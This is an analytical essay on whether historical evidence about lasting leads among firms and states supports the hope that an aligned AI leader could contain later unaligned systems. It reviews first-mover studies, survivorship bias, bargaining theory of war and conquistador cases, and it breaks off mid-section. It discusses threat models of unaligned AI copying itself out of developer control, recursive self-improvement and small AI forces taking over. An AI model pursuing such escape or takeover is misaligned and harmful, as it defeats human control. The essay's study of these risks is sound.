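# Do Historical Lessons About Lasting Leads Apply to Self-Improving AI?

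## The argument from past leaders and what it must show

Companies and governments are building AI systems that do a growing share of skilled human work, and many people who study the risks expect later systems to surpass humans at nearly everything. Much of their concern is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. An unaligned system pursues something else, and a capable enough one could do enormous harm. Even if one developer solved alignment completely, others could still build unaligned systems out of haste, ignorance or malice.

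How much harm a dangerous AI system would do depends a good deal on who is ahead when it appears. The leader is the actor with the most capable AI, and followers are those trying to catch up. Some writers hope that a leader with aligned AI will keep its lead and hold later, more dangerous systems in check, as dominant states and firms have often kept their positions. Others conclude from history that leads erode and that followers join forces against the leader. Both groups apply lessons from organisations that people run to a technology that may do much of its own research, which is harder to justify than it looks.

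### The incumbency argument

The hopeful view, or incumbency argument, has four steps:

1. The first very capable AI systems will be aligned.
2. By the time anyone builds an unaligned system of similar ability, the aligned systems and the people who direct them will have a head start in capability and resources.
3. Among states and firms, actors with a large head start have tended to keep it.
4. So the leader will be able to contain the unaligned systems that come later.

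Containing a system here means either stopping anyone from deploying it or stopping it from causing a catastrophe once it is running.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) gives a reason to believe that alignment comes first. People in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's, and a system that follows instructions looks easier to build than one that shares human values. So the first systems with human-level general ability will probably take orders. That is alignment only in a thin sense, since the orders may be bad. Herd still expects disaster if many groups come to own systems that can improve themselves, perhaps because vicious people will order theirs to attack first while better people hope for peace. The incumbency argument is in effect an answer to this fear, since it holds that the early leader will be too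 far ahead for latecomers to matter.

The head start has to provide some protection. In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith describes how advanced AI could harden the wider world against rogue systems, for example by improving cybersecurity so that such systems find it much harder to copy themselves out of their developer's control or break into other computers. This rests on a general idea about resources, close to what Paul Christiano (2019) named the strategy-stealing assumption, that humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI of similar size could use to gain influence.

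History is used only to support the claim that head starts persist, but much of the argument depends on that claim. The conclusion also requires that the pattern carry over from states and firms to AI, and that staying ahead be enough for containment. Neither is obvious. On the second point, a retailer can keep the largest share of its market for thirty years and still be unable to stop a rival from opening a shop.

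A more military version of the argument is common in writing on competition between the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that AI far beyond human ability will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. In this version, the follower is a rival government with its own AI, whereas in the incumbency argument it is a dangerous AI system or whoever carelessly built one. Evidence about one kind of follower doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

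### The same history, read the other way

The clearest short statement of the opposing case is Christiano's guest note in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had asked whether a single AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Christiano replied that new technologies don't usually give a small group such an advantage. The group is ahead for a while, but it does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It also has a motive to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it. War weakens that motive, since a sale may strengthen an enemy. Even in wartime, coalitions form and share technology among themselves,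 leaving at most a handful of competing factions.

Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader objected that the team need not outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave it smaller than those armies, and that even a 10,000-fold increase would amount to only a modest fraction of world output. The figures are rough, and they treat budget as a measure of strength, although a sudden invention might make a team much stronger than others with the same budget. But they show how large a leap a small leader would need if it had no other advantage.

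Twelve years later, two law professors made a similar case about the American lead over China. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that even before the digital era, weapons spread quickly to any nation with the means to build them, and that AI should spread faster still because digital technology is easier to copy and reverse-engineer. They also suggest that a leader who speeds up may pull its rivals along. Their concern is with leaks to rival governments, not to unaligned AI systems, but every additional developer at the frontier is another chance for someone to build such a system.

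This reading of history depends on leaks and on resistance from rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suppose that AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, with technologies passing gradually through many economies. Other states could then develop and adopt AI too and stay roughly level in military power. If it became clear early that one state's project would end in dominance, they could also interfere by coercion or force before it got there. Rivals who can see that a leader might pull away if left alone have strong reason to interfere.

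In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) uses the same centuries for a different purpose. He grants that no industrial power broke away from the rest, and that there were always several near the front who kept one another in check. But he claims that a power some thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world, and that an AI project in a much faster era would need a far shorter lead, somewhere between 0.3 and 3 years. So history can be evidence that no one held a commanding lead and still suggest what such a lead would have made possible. Kokotajlo calls the piece an argument by analogy, and at best one argument among many.

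### What an argument from analogy needs

The arguments so far are all analogies, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when such arguments are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form. A familiar domain (the source) resembles a less familiar one (the target) in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. In the incumbency argument, the source is the record of states and firms, the target is competition among AI developers and their systems, and the further feature is that leaders stay in front. Critics of the argument use the same source and target but infer a different feature.

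Counting the similarities and differences between AI companies and past leaders can't settle whether such an argument holds, because most of them have no bearing on whether leaders last. AI companies have investors, rivals, patents and payrolls, like other companies. They also make a product that can write software, which railways and oil companies did not.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a better test in 1966. The known similarities must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over to the target, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could work in the target. Hesse added that no known difference between the two domains may involve the essential properties or causes of the source. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a flowing fluid. The analogy served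 them very well, but they later discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, so on Hesse's account the analogy was no longer acceptable, however many other similarities remained.

Paul Bartha's 2010 version also covers mathematics, where the connection within the source is a proof instead of a cause. The arguer must state what connects the known similarities to the further feature in the source, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it.

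Anyone making the incumbency argument must first explain why past leaders stayed ahead. Suppose a firm did so through network effects, meaning that each new customer made the product more useful to all the others. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few such effects and that it would be a mistake to count on them for a lasting lead. If they are right, that firm's long lead is no evidence that an AI lead would last, even if the firm made computers.

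Other causes of lasting leads might carry over better to AI. Arbel and Tokson name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on computer chips, and stealth aircraft. They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. They argue that AI is different because its advances spread through published papers, paid access to the models and researchers who change employers. Yet they also say that much of the American lead used to rest on chips, data and the capital to train the largest models, and they see chip design, data centres and power generation as the most likely route to a sustainable lead. An AI lead therefore seems to depend on several things, some of which may spread to rivals much faster than others.

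The pessimists' analogy has to pass the same test. Kokotajlo recalls that Britain tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and expertise past customs officials. He replies that whole economies are a lot leakier than AI projects. He offers little evidence for this and says he isn't particularly confident in his wider claim about leaks and spies. Still, it is the right kind of reply, because it identifies how Britain lost its lead and gives a reason to think less would leak from an AI project.

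A defender of the incumbency argument might object that this standard is too demanding, since leaders do last even if nobody knows exactly why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this objection some support, calling Hesse's insistence on known causes too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because they attracted laboratory electricity. He knew of no cause that tied the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but he had a strong correlation, which was enough to make the idea plausible.

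But a correlation is only as reliable as the sample behind it. A list of dominant firms and victorious empires leaves out those that led for a time and then declined, and however closely an AI company resembles the survivors, the sample is still biased. Franklin also needed much less from his analogy. He wanted a reason to run an experiment, and he ended his list by calling for one. An analogy can justify an experiment without making its conclusion probable. Someone who would let AI development continue, trusting the leader to contain whatever comes later, needs the conclusion to be highly probable, because a failed trial could be a catastrophe.

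### What a lead is and what it can do

The word "lead" covers several quantities, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. Lead time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If *L*(*t*) and *F*(*t*) are the abilities of leader and follower at time *t*, the lead time is the *T* for which *F*(*t* + *T*) = *L*(*t*). Capability gap is how much more the leader can do than the follower at one moment, expressed as the difference *L*(*t*) − *F*(*t*) or the ratio *L*(*t*) / *F*(*t*). Share of resources, which appears in neither formula, is the leader's portion of the money, computing hardware, energy and skilled people that matter for the contest.

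A large lead in one of these quantities does not imply a large lead in the others. A laboratory with a few hundred staff may have the best AI model in the world but only a tiny share of the world's computers. A follower six months behind may have a slightly worse model or a far worse one, depending on how much progress the leader makes in six months. In Grace's summary, Bostrom observes that leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. That is a claim about lead time, whereas Christiano's point about a billion-dollar team concerns resources, so both could be right.

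What the lead is supposed to do matters just as much. It might persist for years, grow, or let the leader control what others do, and persistence is poor evidence of such control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in each and, on this account, still failed to change the regime or secure victory for the side it favoured. Mateusz's more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with stone-age tools and have met attempts at contact with violence. No technological gap on Earth is wider, yet outsiders still can't impose their will there without doing harm they would find morally unacceptable. Mateusz acknowledges that industrial countries have little to gain from the island, which makes it weaker evidence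 than the wars.

Containing unaligned AI takes less than ruling the world, but it still requires control, not just a lead. It also depends on whether attack or defence is easier. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on how defensive uses of AI might help, describes a many-to-one problem in which the defender has to secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one success. A leader with ten times the follower's resources might be safe if both had to fight over the same territory, but much less safe if the follower could choose any one of a thousand targets. Whether a difference between AI and past rivals is essential therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn. A difference that doesn't affect the claim that leaders stay ahead may still invalidate the claim that they can contain everyone else.

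Decisive strategic advantage is the most extreme degree of control. Katzke and Futerman use a narrower military term. It requires a very rapid leap in military capability, because gradual progress gives rivals time to match it or intervene, and the leap must undermine existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. The think tank RAND uses "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance. Grace cautions in her notes on Bostrom that the copies of one AI program could together be far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies. Writers on AI leads often overlook this point, but inventors of successful technologies usually sell them to buyers who use them for their own ends.

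The usual reason to expect an AI lead to grow is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. The essay *The Problem* connects this feedback loop with the mathematician I. J. Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" and attributes it to AI being digital, which lets developers, or the system itself, redesign it quickly. Mateusz says the loop starts when AI replaces human intelligence as the main driver of AI progress. From then on, many copies of a system can work at once and think faster than people do, so an improvement in AI adds more to AI progress than an equal improvement in human researchers would.

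A loop of this kind need not accelerate forever, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would give anyone a lasting lead. They argue that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would hold the process back. The follower can also enter the loop later. Past leaders had weaker loops, in which profits paid for research and conquests paid for armies, so AI would not be the first case in which success leads to more success. How strong the feedback is and what the follower gets from it are empirical questions.

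### Where AI may break the analogy

AI may differ from states and firms in at least five ways that affect whether leaders stay ahead or fall back. Diffusion, the spread of a technology by sale, publication, imitation, theft or the movement of people, may be faster or slower for AI than it was for steamships or machine tools. A follower may be able to copy a finished AI system, or train its own on the outputs of a better one, whereas no rival could copy an entire company or army. AI may take over the research that improves it, which would change how fast a gap opens and whether it closes again. An organisation of AI systems may make and carry out decisions far faster than one that must wait for people to discuss and approve them. Finally, the rival may be an unaligned AI system, with aims and weaknesses unlike those of the governments and companies that past leaders faced.

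## What the record of business leaders shows once failures are counted

Firms are a good test of the claim that early leads last, because thousands have competed in separate markets and left behind sales figures, advertisements and trade reports. The best-known evidence for the claim is a 1983 list in the trade magazine *Advertising Age* of 25 brands that had led their product categories in 1923. Nineteen still led in 1983, four had slipped to second place, one had slipped to third, and one was somewhere in the top five. If about three-quarters of these brands could keep their lead through a depression and a world war, a leading AI developer might expect to keep its own for the few years that matter.

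### Twenty-five brands out of a hundred

The list is less impressive on a closer look. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reprints it in full. Thirteen of the 25 products are things people eat, drink or chew, such as bacon, canned milk, soup and tea. Most of the others are household staples like soap, paint and toothpaste, and the only machines are Kodak's cameras and Singer's sewing machines. Soup in 1983 was much the same product as soup in 1923, so a rival with better technology posed little threat to Campbell's.

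The 25 brands came from a larger set. In 2000 Peter Golder, a marketing professor, extended the comparison to 100 consumer-goods categories and used more reliable market shares from 1997. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) reports that Golder found only 23% of the 1923 leaders still led, and nearly half were still in the top five.

The later end date explains little of the drop. Suppose that a leader runs the same risk of losing its place every year. If 76% of leaders last 60 years, that risk is a little under 0.5% a year, and about 71% of them should last the 74 years to 1997. Golder's 23% implies a risk of about 2% a year, more than four times as high. (Both figures assume that a brand leading at both dates led throughout.)

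Most of the difference comes from the choice of categories. Bronnenberg and Dubé attribute the 1983 result to a selective focus on food. Someone can compile such a list without meaning to mislead, because categories with a famous old leader come to mind first, and a product that people have stopped buying has no current leader to look up. Thompson (2010), in *Golder's historical method in research in marketing*, observes that later researchers recognised Golder's method but largely ignored his finding.

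Another weakness of the list as evidence about head starts is that it begins with firms that were already leading in 1923, few of which had been first to sell their product. Golder and Tellis could trace 12 of the 25 categories back to their beginnings. The lasting leader was also the first seller in only one of them, vegetable shortening. Kellogg entered the cereal business 43 years after a brand called Granula, and Gillette sold its first safety razor 27 years after a brand called Star.

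### How studies of pioneers lost the failures

Many studies in the 1980s examined whether the first seller in a market keeps its lead, and they seemed to show that it does. Most of the evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategies), a large database of businesses. As Tellis and Golder recount in *First to Market, First to Fail?* (1996), market pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of around 30%, compared with 19% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. More than 70% of market leaders were pioneers. Researchers using a second database, ASSESSOR, got similar results and knew of no pioneer in their sample that had failed.

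Both databases covered only firms still in business, which introduced survivorship bias, the error that arises when failed cases are missing from the sample. If ten firms each open a new market and five go bankrupt, a survey of existing firms will include only the other five, and pioneers will appear never to fail.

Self-reporting made the first error worse. The databases relied on one employee at each firm to report when it had entered the market or whether it had been a pioneer. That employee might have joined decades later, and people at successful firms like to think their firm was first. PIMS also defined a pioneer loosely, as "one of the pioneers", so several competitors in one market could call themselves pioneers, and 52% of the businesses in its database did. MarketingProfs, a site for marketing professionals, calls this self-report bias and points out that the true pioneers have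 often failed and been forgotten.

Golder and Tellis tried to avoid both errors by working as historians do. They looked for reports written when each market was young, by people with no stake in the outcome, and checked the sources against one another. They found usable information in 450 articles and 125 books. To show why early reports matter, they point out that *Financial World* in the 1960s described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of franchising and the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains". Most people today would guess that the magazine meant McDonald's.

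They defined a market pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling in that category under its original brand name. Their main results cover 36 categories in three groups: 17 fairly recent consumer products, 12 categories from the 1923 list, and seven chosen because each contained a famous pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. They added 14 older categories, including flour and soap, whose pioneers nobody could identify. The sample wasn't random, but the second and third groups should have favoured pioneers.

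Even so, 17 of the 36 pioneers (47%) had failed. The average market share of all 36 was 10%, and only four (11%) still led around 1990. For the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, Golder and Tellis could also measure how long the pioneer had led. The average was 12 years, but a few long leads raised it, and the median was only five.

Being first does not fully explain even the four successes. Bell kept its lead in telephones after giving up 20% of its revenue for 17 years to settle a patent dispute. Coca-Cola's early recipe contained cocaine and caffeine, which probably encouraged repeat sales. RCA was still the leading brand of colour television, but General Electric had sold the business to a French company because it wasn't profitable enough. Golder and Tellis found only one clear case where being first led to a lasting lead, Crisco shortening.

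Their figures also show how much survivorship bias had inflated the older estimates. The 19 pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%. The 17 that failed had a share of zero, so the average for all 36 is

(19 × 19% + 17 × 0%) / 36 ≈ 10%.

Leaving out the failed firms would therefore have nearly doubled the apparent reward for being first. But 19% is still well short of the 30% in the older studies. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest of the gap mainly to those studies misidentifying the pioneer. One listed Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years earlier. Many people likewise credit Apple with the first personal computer, although a company named MITS was selling one before Apple did.

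Some of Golder and Tellis's choices are debatable. Trommer's sold its light beer in Brooklyn, and a researcher who counted only national launches would leave it out and find fewer failures. A discontinued brand isn't always a commercial failure either, since a firm can make good money for a few years and then leave the market. But Golder and Tellis studied only products that eventually caught on, which excludes firms that pioneered products nobody wanted, so the 47% failure rate may be too low.

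### Where going first helped

First entrants survived more often than early followers in American industrial goods. Researchers compared 167 first entrants with 267 early followers in markets that opened between the 1960s and the 1980s. They used the Thomas Register, an annual buying guide that lists the country's manufacturers by product, to date each firm's entry and exit without relying on anyone's memory. Ten years after entering, 66% of the first entrants were still selling, compared with 48% of the followers.

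This is compatible with the 47% failure rate. Golder and Tellis counted failures over the whole life of a brand, in some cases more than a century, and more firms will fail in that time than in ten years. The industrial data also let us compare the failure rates of pioneers and followers, which their data could not. Anyone deciding whether to go first needs that comparison, because many followers fail too.

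Much of the first entrants' advantage came from the time they had the market to themselves. The ten-year count includes those years, when survival was easier. When the researchers measured survival for both groups from the year the first follower arrived, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 7, which could be chance in a sample of this size. But after they adjusted for firm size, industry growth and similar factors, a smaller, statistically significant advantage remained.

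The sample has a survivorship problem of its own, because it contains only markets that lasted at least ten years. The researchers found new markets by comparing editions of the Register that were ten or twenty years apart, so they missed any that opened and soon closed. The pioneers of those markets failed, so 66% is almost certainly too high as a new pioneer's chance of lasting ten years. Any followers failed too, which makes it hard to say how counting those markets would change the gap between the groups.

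Pioneers were more likely to survive the longer they had been alone in the market, which is consistent with the incumbency argument. But followers did best when they entered about two years after the pioneer, late enough to learn from its experience and early enough to catch up, so a short head start may help the follower too. Survival is also a much lower bar than leadership. A firm with a few loyal customers counts as a survivor, but it would not be expected to hold its rivals in check.

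Researchers have never settled whether being first is generally an advantage, and their answers depend heavily on what they measure. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1997 analysis by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon, who found that studies using market share to measure success were far more likely to favour pioneers. When they set aside those studies and some with other doubtful designs, the advantage disappeared. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first lowered profits in the long run. Marvin Lieberman, who helped to popularise the term "first-mover advantage" in 1988, now thinks first movers don't do well on balance, though being first helps in some circumstances.

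### Early leaders and how long they last

Golder and Tellis identified an "early leader" in each category, the firm with the largest market share when sales first began to grow quickly. On average, these firms entered 13 years after the pioneer.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading around 1990 | 11% | 53% |
| Still leading, categories begun after 1945 | 6% | 44% |

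The early leaders' 28% is very close to the share that older studies had credited to pioneers. Golder and Tellis suspect that those studies had often counted early leaders as pioneers. They think early leaders did well by spotting a growing market and committing large resources to it. Procter & Gamble, for example, launched Pampers 11 years after Chux, the first disposable nappy in their data, and was still the market leader three decades later.

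The table makes entering late look safer than it was. The pioneer column includes every first seller, successful or not, while the other column includes only firms that had already beaten their rivals to the top of a growing market. It leaves out all the followers that tried to do the same and failed. This is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended in the result one wants to explain. The table is better evidence about how long a firm tends to stay in front once it leads a growing market.

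A later, fuller study, *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013), recorded the leading brand in 125 categories at seven dates between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leaders lost their position in as little as 12 years or as many as 52, depending on the period and the kind of product. Leads lasted longest in food and household supplies and were shorter in clothing and durable goods. They have also become markedly shorter in recent decades. In Tuck School of Business' *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, Golder says a leading brand can expect to keep its position for 11 to 16 years in mature markets and for less time in technology products.

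A lead can look secure from one year to the next and still be short by these standards. *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that about 95% of leading brands keep first place for another year. If every brand faced the same risk every year, the share still in first place after *n* years would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below one half in the fourteenth year. The real pattern is less regular because some brands are much safer than others, but a few years in first place are still weak support for the incumbency argument.

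Leaders that fall seldom come back. The researchers compared the leader at one date with the leader at the next in 500 cases. The same brand led at both dates in 330 of them, and a former leader returned to first place in only 18. A return is possible only when the lead changes hands, which happened 170 times, so former leaders regained first place in roughly one change in nine. That is still low, though higher than the usual figure of 4%, which is a share of all 500 cases. Quarterly sales data from 2003 to 2008 show more movement. *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership*, in strategy+business, reports that 1,004 fallen leaders were back on top within three quarters, but only 219 returned in the next 13.

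These figures may still slightly overstate leaders' success because the researchers dropped products whose popularity had collapsed, such as typewriters and fountain pens. A company that led the typewriter business until people stopped buying typewriters lost its position, but the data exclude that kind of loss. Such losses could matter for AI, since a developer might have the best system of one kind just as another kind replaces it.

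There is also good evidence that some leads last for decades. Bronnenberg and Dubé review research on packaged goods, the food and household products that people buy repeatedly. For 27 such products, a brand's market share in an American region around 2007 closely matched its share there in the 1950s and 1960s. In a study of six products, the order in which the surviving brands had arrived in a city, often a century earlier, predicted their ranking there today. That study also leaves out brands that arrived early and failed, but the persistence is real, and researchers partly understand its cause.

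Habit is part of why leading brands last. When Americans move to another state, about 60% of the gap between the brand choices typical of their old state and those of the new one closes almost at once. Researchers attribute that part to what sellers do in each state, such as the prices and promotions they offer. The other 40% comes from lasting preferences, and it fades so slowly that more than half of it remains after 20 years. Blind taste tests since the 1930s have shown that people stay loyal even to brands they can't tell apart. Habit and marketing are the kind of causes that Hesse asked for in an analogy, but they don't transfer well to AI. Although they may keep customers with a familiar chatbot, they wouldn't stop a rival from building a more capable system or a dangerous one.

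### Pioneer or early leader

How much this should worry a leading AI developer depends on whether it is more like a pioneer or an early leader. The record suggests that another firm will probably overtake a pioneer, while an early leader has about an even chance of staying in front for decades.

There is a decent case that today's leading AI companies are early leaders rather than pioneers. None of them sold the first chatbot or the first product based on machine learning. They built on decades of work by universities and older firms, then spent enormous sums as demand took off, much as Golder and Tellis's early leaders did. An early leader can also overtake a pioneer quickly. Remington-Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951, IBM made its first sale two years later, and by 1955 it dominated the market. On this view, the AI industry has already been through the stage at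 which most pioneers fail.

But the incumbency argument is about AI far more capable than today's chatbots, and whoever builds that first will be a pioneer again. Its version of the technology will be the earliest and least reliable, and followers can learn from its mistakes, often at lower cost. Golder and Tellis used broad product categories because, if researchers divide markets finely enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something. Likewise, a company can be an early leader in AI as a whole and a pioneer in AI that does its own research.

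Rapid technological change also hurts leaders. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods but only 28% in non-durables, and they attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, cited in UCLA Anderson Review, found that pioneers did best where both the market and the technology changed slowly. Lanzolla and two colleagues later found that European companies that had pioneered second-generation mobile networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

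If AI goes through generations in the same way, even an established leader may have to win its position again with each one. Some firms manage this, although incumbents are often slow to adapt. Gillette stayed ahead in razors by repeatedly launching new products that took sales from its old ones.

Money improves a pioneer's odds but doesn't remove the risk. MITS and Trommer's were small, and a leading AI company has far more to spend than they did. But Xerox was already a major company when it pioneered the fax machine in 1964, and Sharp later took the lead. In many of these markets the eventual winner was a large firm that arrived late and invested heavily, such as IBM or General Electric. This pattern fits the incumbency argument's claim about superior resources better than its claim about being early. It also suggests that an AI developer could lose its lead if richer companies or governments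 are among its followers.

Pioneers seem to be the closer comparison for the incumbency argument, which begins with the first very capable systems and not with the winner of an established market. But even the more favorable comparison, with early leaders, would offer little protection. The early leaders in Golder and Tellis's sample had an average market share of 28%, so other firms made nearly three quarters of the sales. That share is a good result for a soap company, but a leader trying to contain dangerous AI would have to worry about what the other firms were building.

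## Which wars and conquests are chosen as precedents

Companies seldom try to stop rivals from making a product at all, so writers who want cases of a leader controlling others usually turn to war and conquest. Military history leaves out cases too, just as the business databases left out bankrupt pioneers. Many confrontations never become wars, because the weaker side gives in or the stronger side decides that a fight isn't worthwhile. Leaving out the surrenders makes strong states look weaker than they were. People also mostly retell the expeditions that ended in spectacular victories, which makes small attackers look more dangerous than they were.

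### Disputes that never become wars

War destroys things that both sides value, so they should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

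More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the damage war would do to A and B, as fractions of the value of what is at stake. If the two states can divide the stakes and neither seeks risk, both would rather settle than fight when A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and both sides know all the numbers, A's best demand is *p* + *b*, or everything if *p* + *b* is more than 1. B accepts, so there is no war.

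Now suppose A is much stronger, with a 95% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $75 to A and −$15 to B, so B does better by handing over the entire $100. A historian listing wars would have no reason to include this dispute, even though A got everything it wanted.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. First, a state may be unable to trust its opponent to keep a bargain, for example because the opponent will be stronger next year and can then demand more. Second, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not convince the Russians by saying so, since a weak Japan would have said the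 same.

So the wars that happen are disproportionately those in which the outcome was in doubt or someone had misjudged it. Erik Gartzke took this reasoning further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that if uncertainty is necessary for war, explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this affects a success rate. Suppose strong states make demands on weak ones 100 times. The weak state gives in 60 times and fights 40 times, and the strong state wins 28 of the wars. A list of wars would show a 70% success rate for strong states, but if the 60 concessions are included, they got their way in 88% of the disputes. Now suppose they also wanted to control another 50 weak states but left them alone because a war did not seem worth fighting. They then got what they wanted in 88 of 150 cases,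 or 59%. Nobody can tell whether a list of wars overstates or understates the success of strong states without knowing how many cases of each kind it leaves out.

Selection can even make a cause appear to have the opposite effect. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers disagreed over how often a state's threats deter an attack on a country it wants to protect. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of those crises as real tests and found at most two successes. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, traces much of the disagreement to which states enter a crisis. A state that expects firm resistance will start a crisis only if it badly wants what it is after, which makes it hard to deter. The most believable threats therefore tend to fail once a crisis has begun, although similar threats may have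 prevented many other crises from starting. Lebow and Stein had discarded the cases with less believable threats, which left them with the ones most likely to fail.

### Conquests that become famous

A simpler problem with accounts of conquest is that they overrepresent successes. Successful conquerors founded colonies, commissioned chronicles and had cities named after them, while expeditions that starved left little to write about. The table below gives invented figures for 40 small forces that set out to conquer much larger states.

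| Result | Expeditions | Appear in a popular history |
|---|---|---|
| Conquered the target | 4 | 4 |
| Lost a major battle | 6 | 1 |
| Turned back, starved or sank | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 5 |

The true success rate is 4 in 40, or 10%, but a reader who knows only the popular history will estimate 4 in 5, or 80%, even if every fact in the book is correct. The same selection on the outcome made entering a market late look so safe. It distorts explanations as well as rates. If all the famous conquerors were bold, boldness looks like the reason they won, but the commanders who drowned may have been just as bold.

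### Germany in 1910

One of the best-known military arguments about AI leads relies on an imagined war rather than a historical one. Kokotajlo argues that a thirty-year lead would once have been enough to take over the world. He uses chess's Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should win about 90% of the time. He estimates that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. His example is Germany in 1939, transported whole to 1910 and fighting the rest of the world. As evidence, he cites steamships and aircraft that could have destroyed whole fleets of their predecessors, and the few advanced powers that divided up most of the world between them.

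The obvious objection is that German tanks might have crossed the France of 1910 very quickly and then run out of fuel. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade, some of it with the Soviet Union, and had not stockpiled enough fuel and munitions for a long war. The world of 1910 had neither the trade networks nor the factories to keep a mechanised army moving. A defender of the example can answer that Germany would have seized western Europe before its stocks ran out, then spent a year or two adapting captured industry. But that industry would have helped only if it could produce fuel and steel in the quantity and quality the army needed, and much of the industry of 1910 could not.

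Nobody can settle this by experiment, but the objection exposes a weakness in the argument. Rating a state like a chess player treats its strength as independent of its surroundings, when much of Germany's strength came from its suppliers. The choice of weapons also favors the argument, because warships and aircraft improved faster than almost anything else in those decades. Controlling a hostile city still took large numbers of foot soldiers, whose advantage over those of 30 years earlier was far smaller. The example makes it plausible that a 30-year lead would win battles at sea and in the air, but it is much weaker evidence that the leader could have governed the world afterwards.

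### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The conquistadors, by contrast, are real cases that count against the incumbency argument. In an essay on three of them, Kokotajlo argues that a small force has occasionally conquered a large part of the world with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. If so, an AI system with few resources might do the same, even if others control most of the money and weapons.

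Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, by Kokotajlo's count. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000 people, and ruled through him for a time. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and added the survivors to his army. He lost the capital to a revolt but retook it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and then took the capital, Cuzco. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

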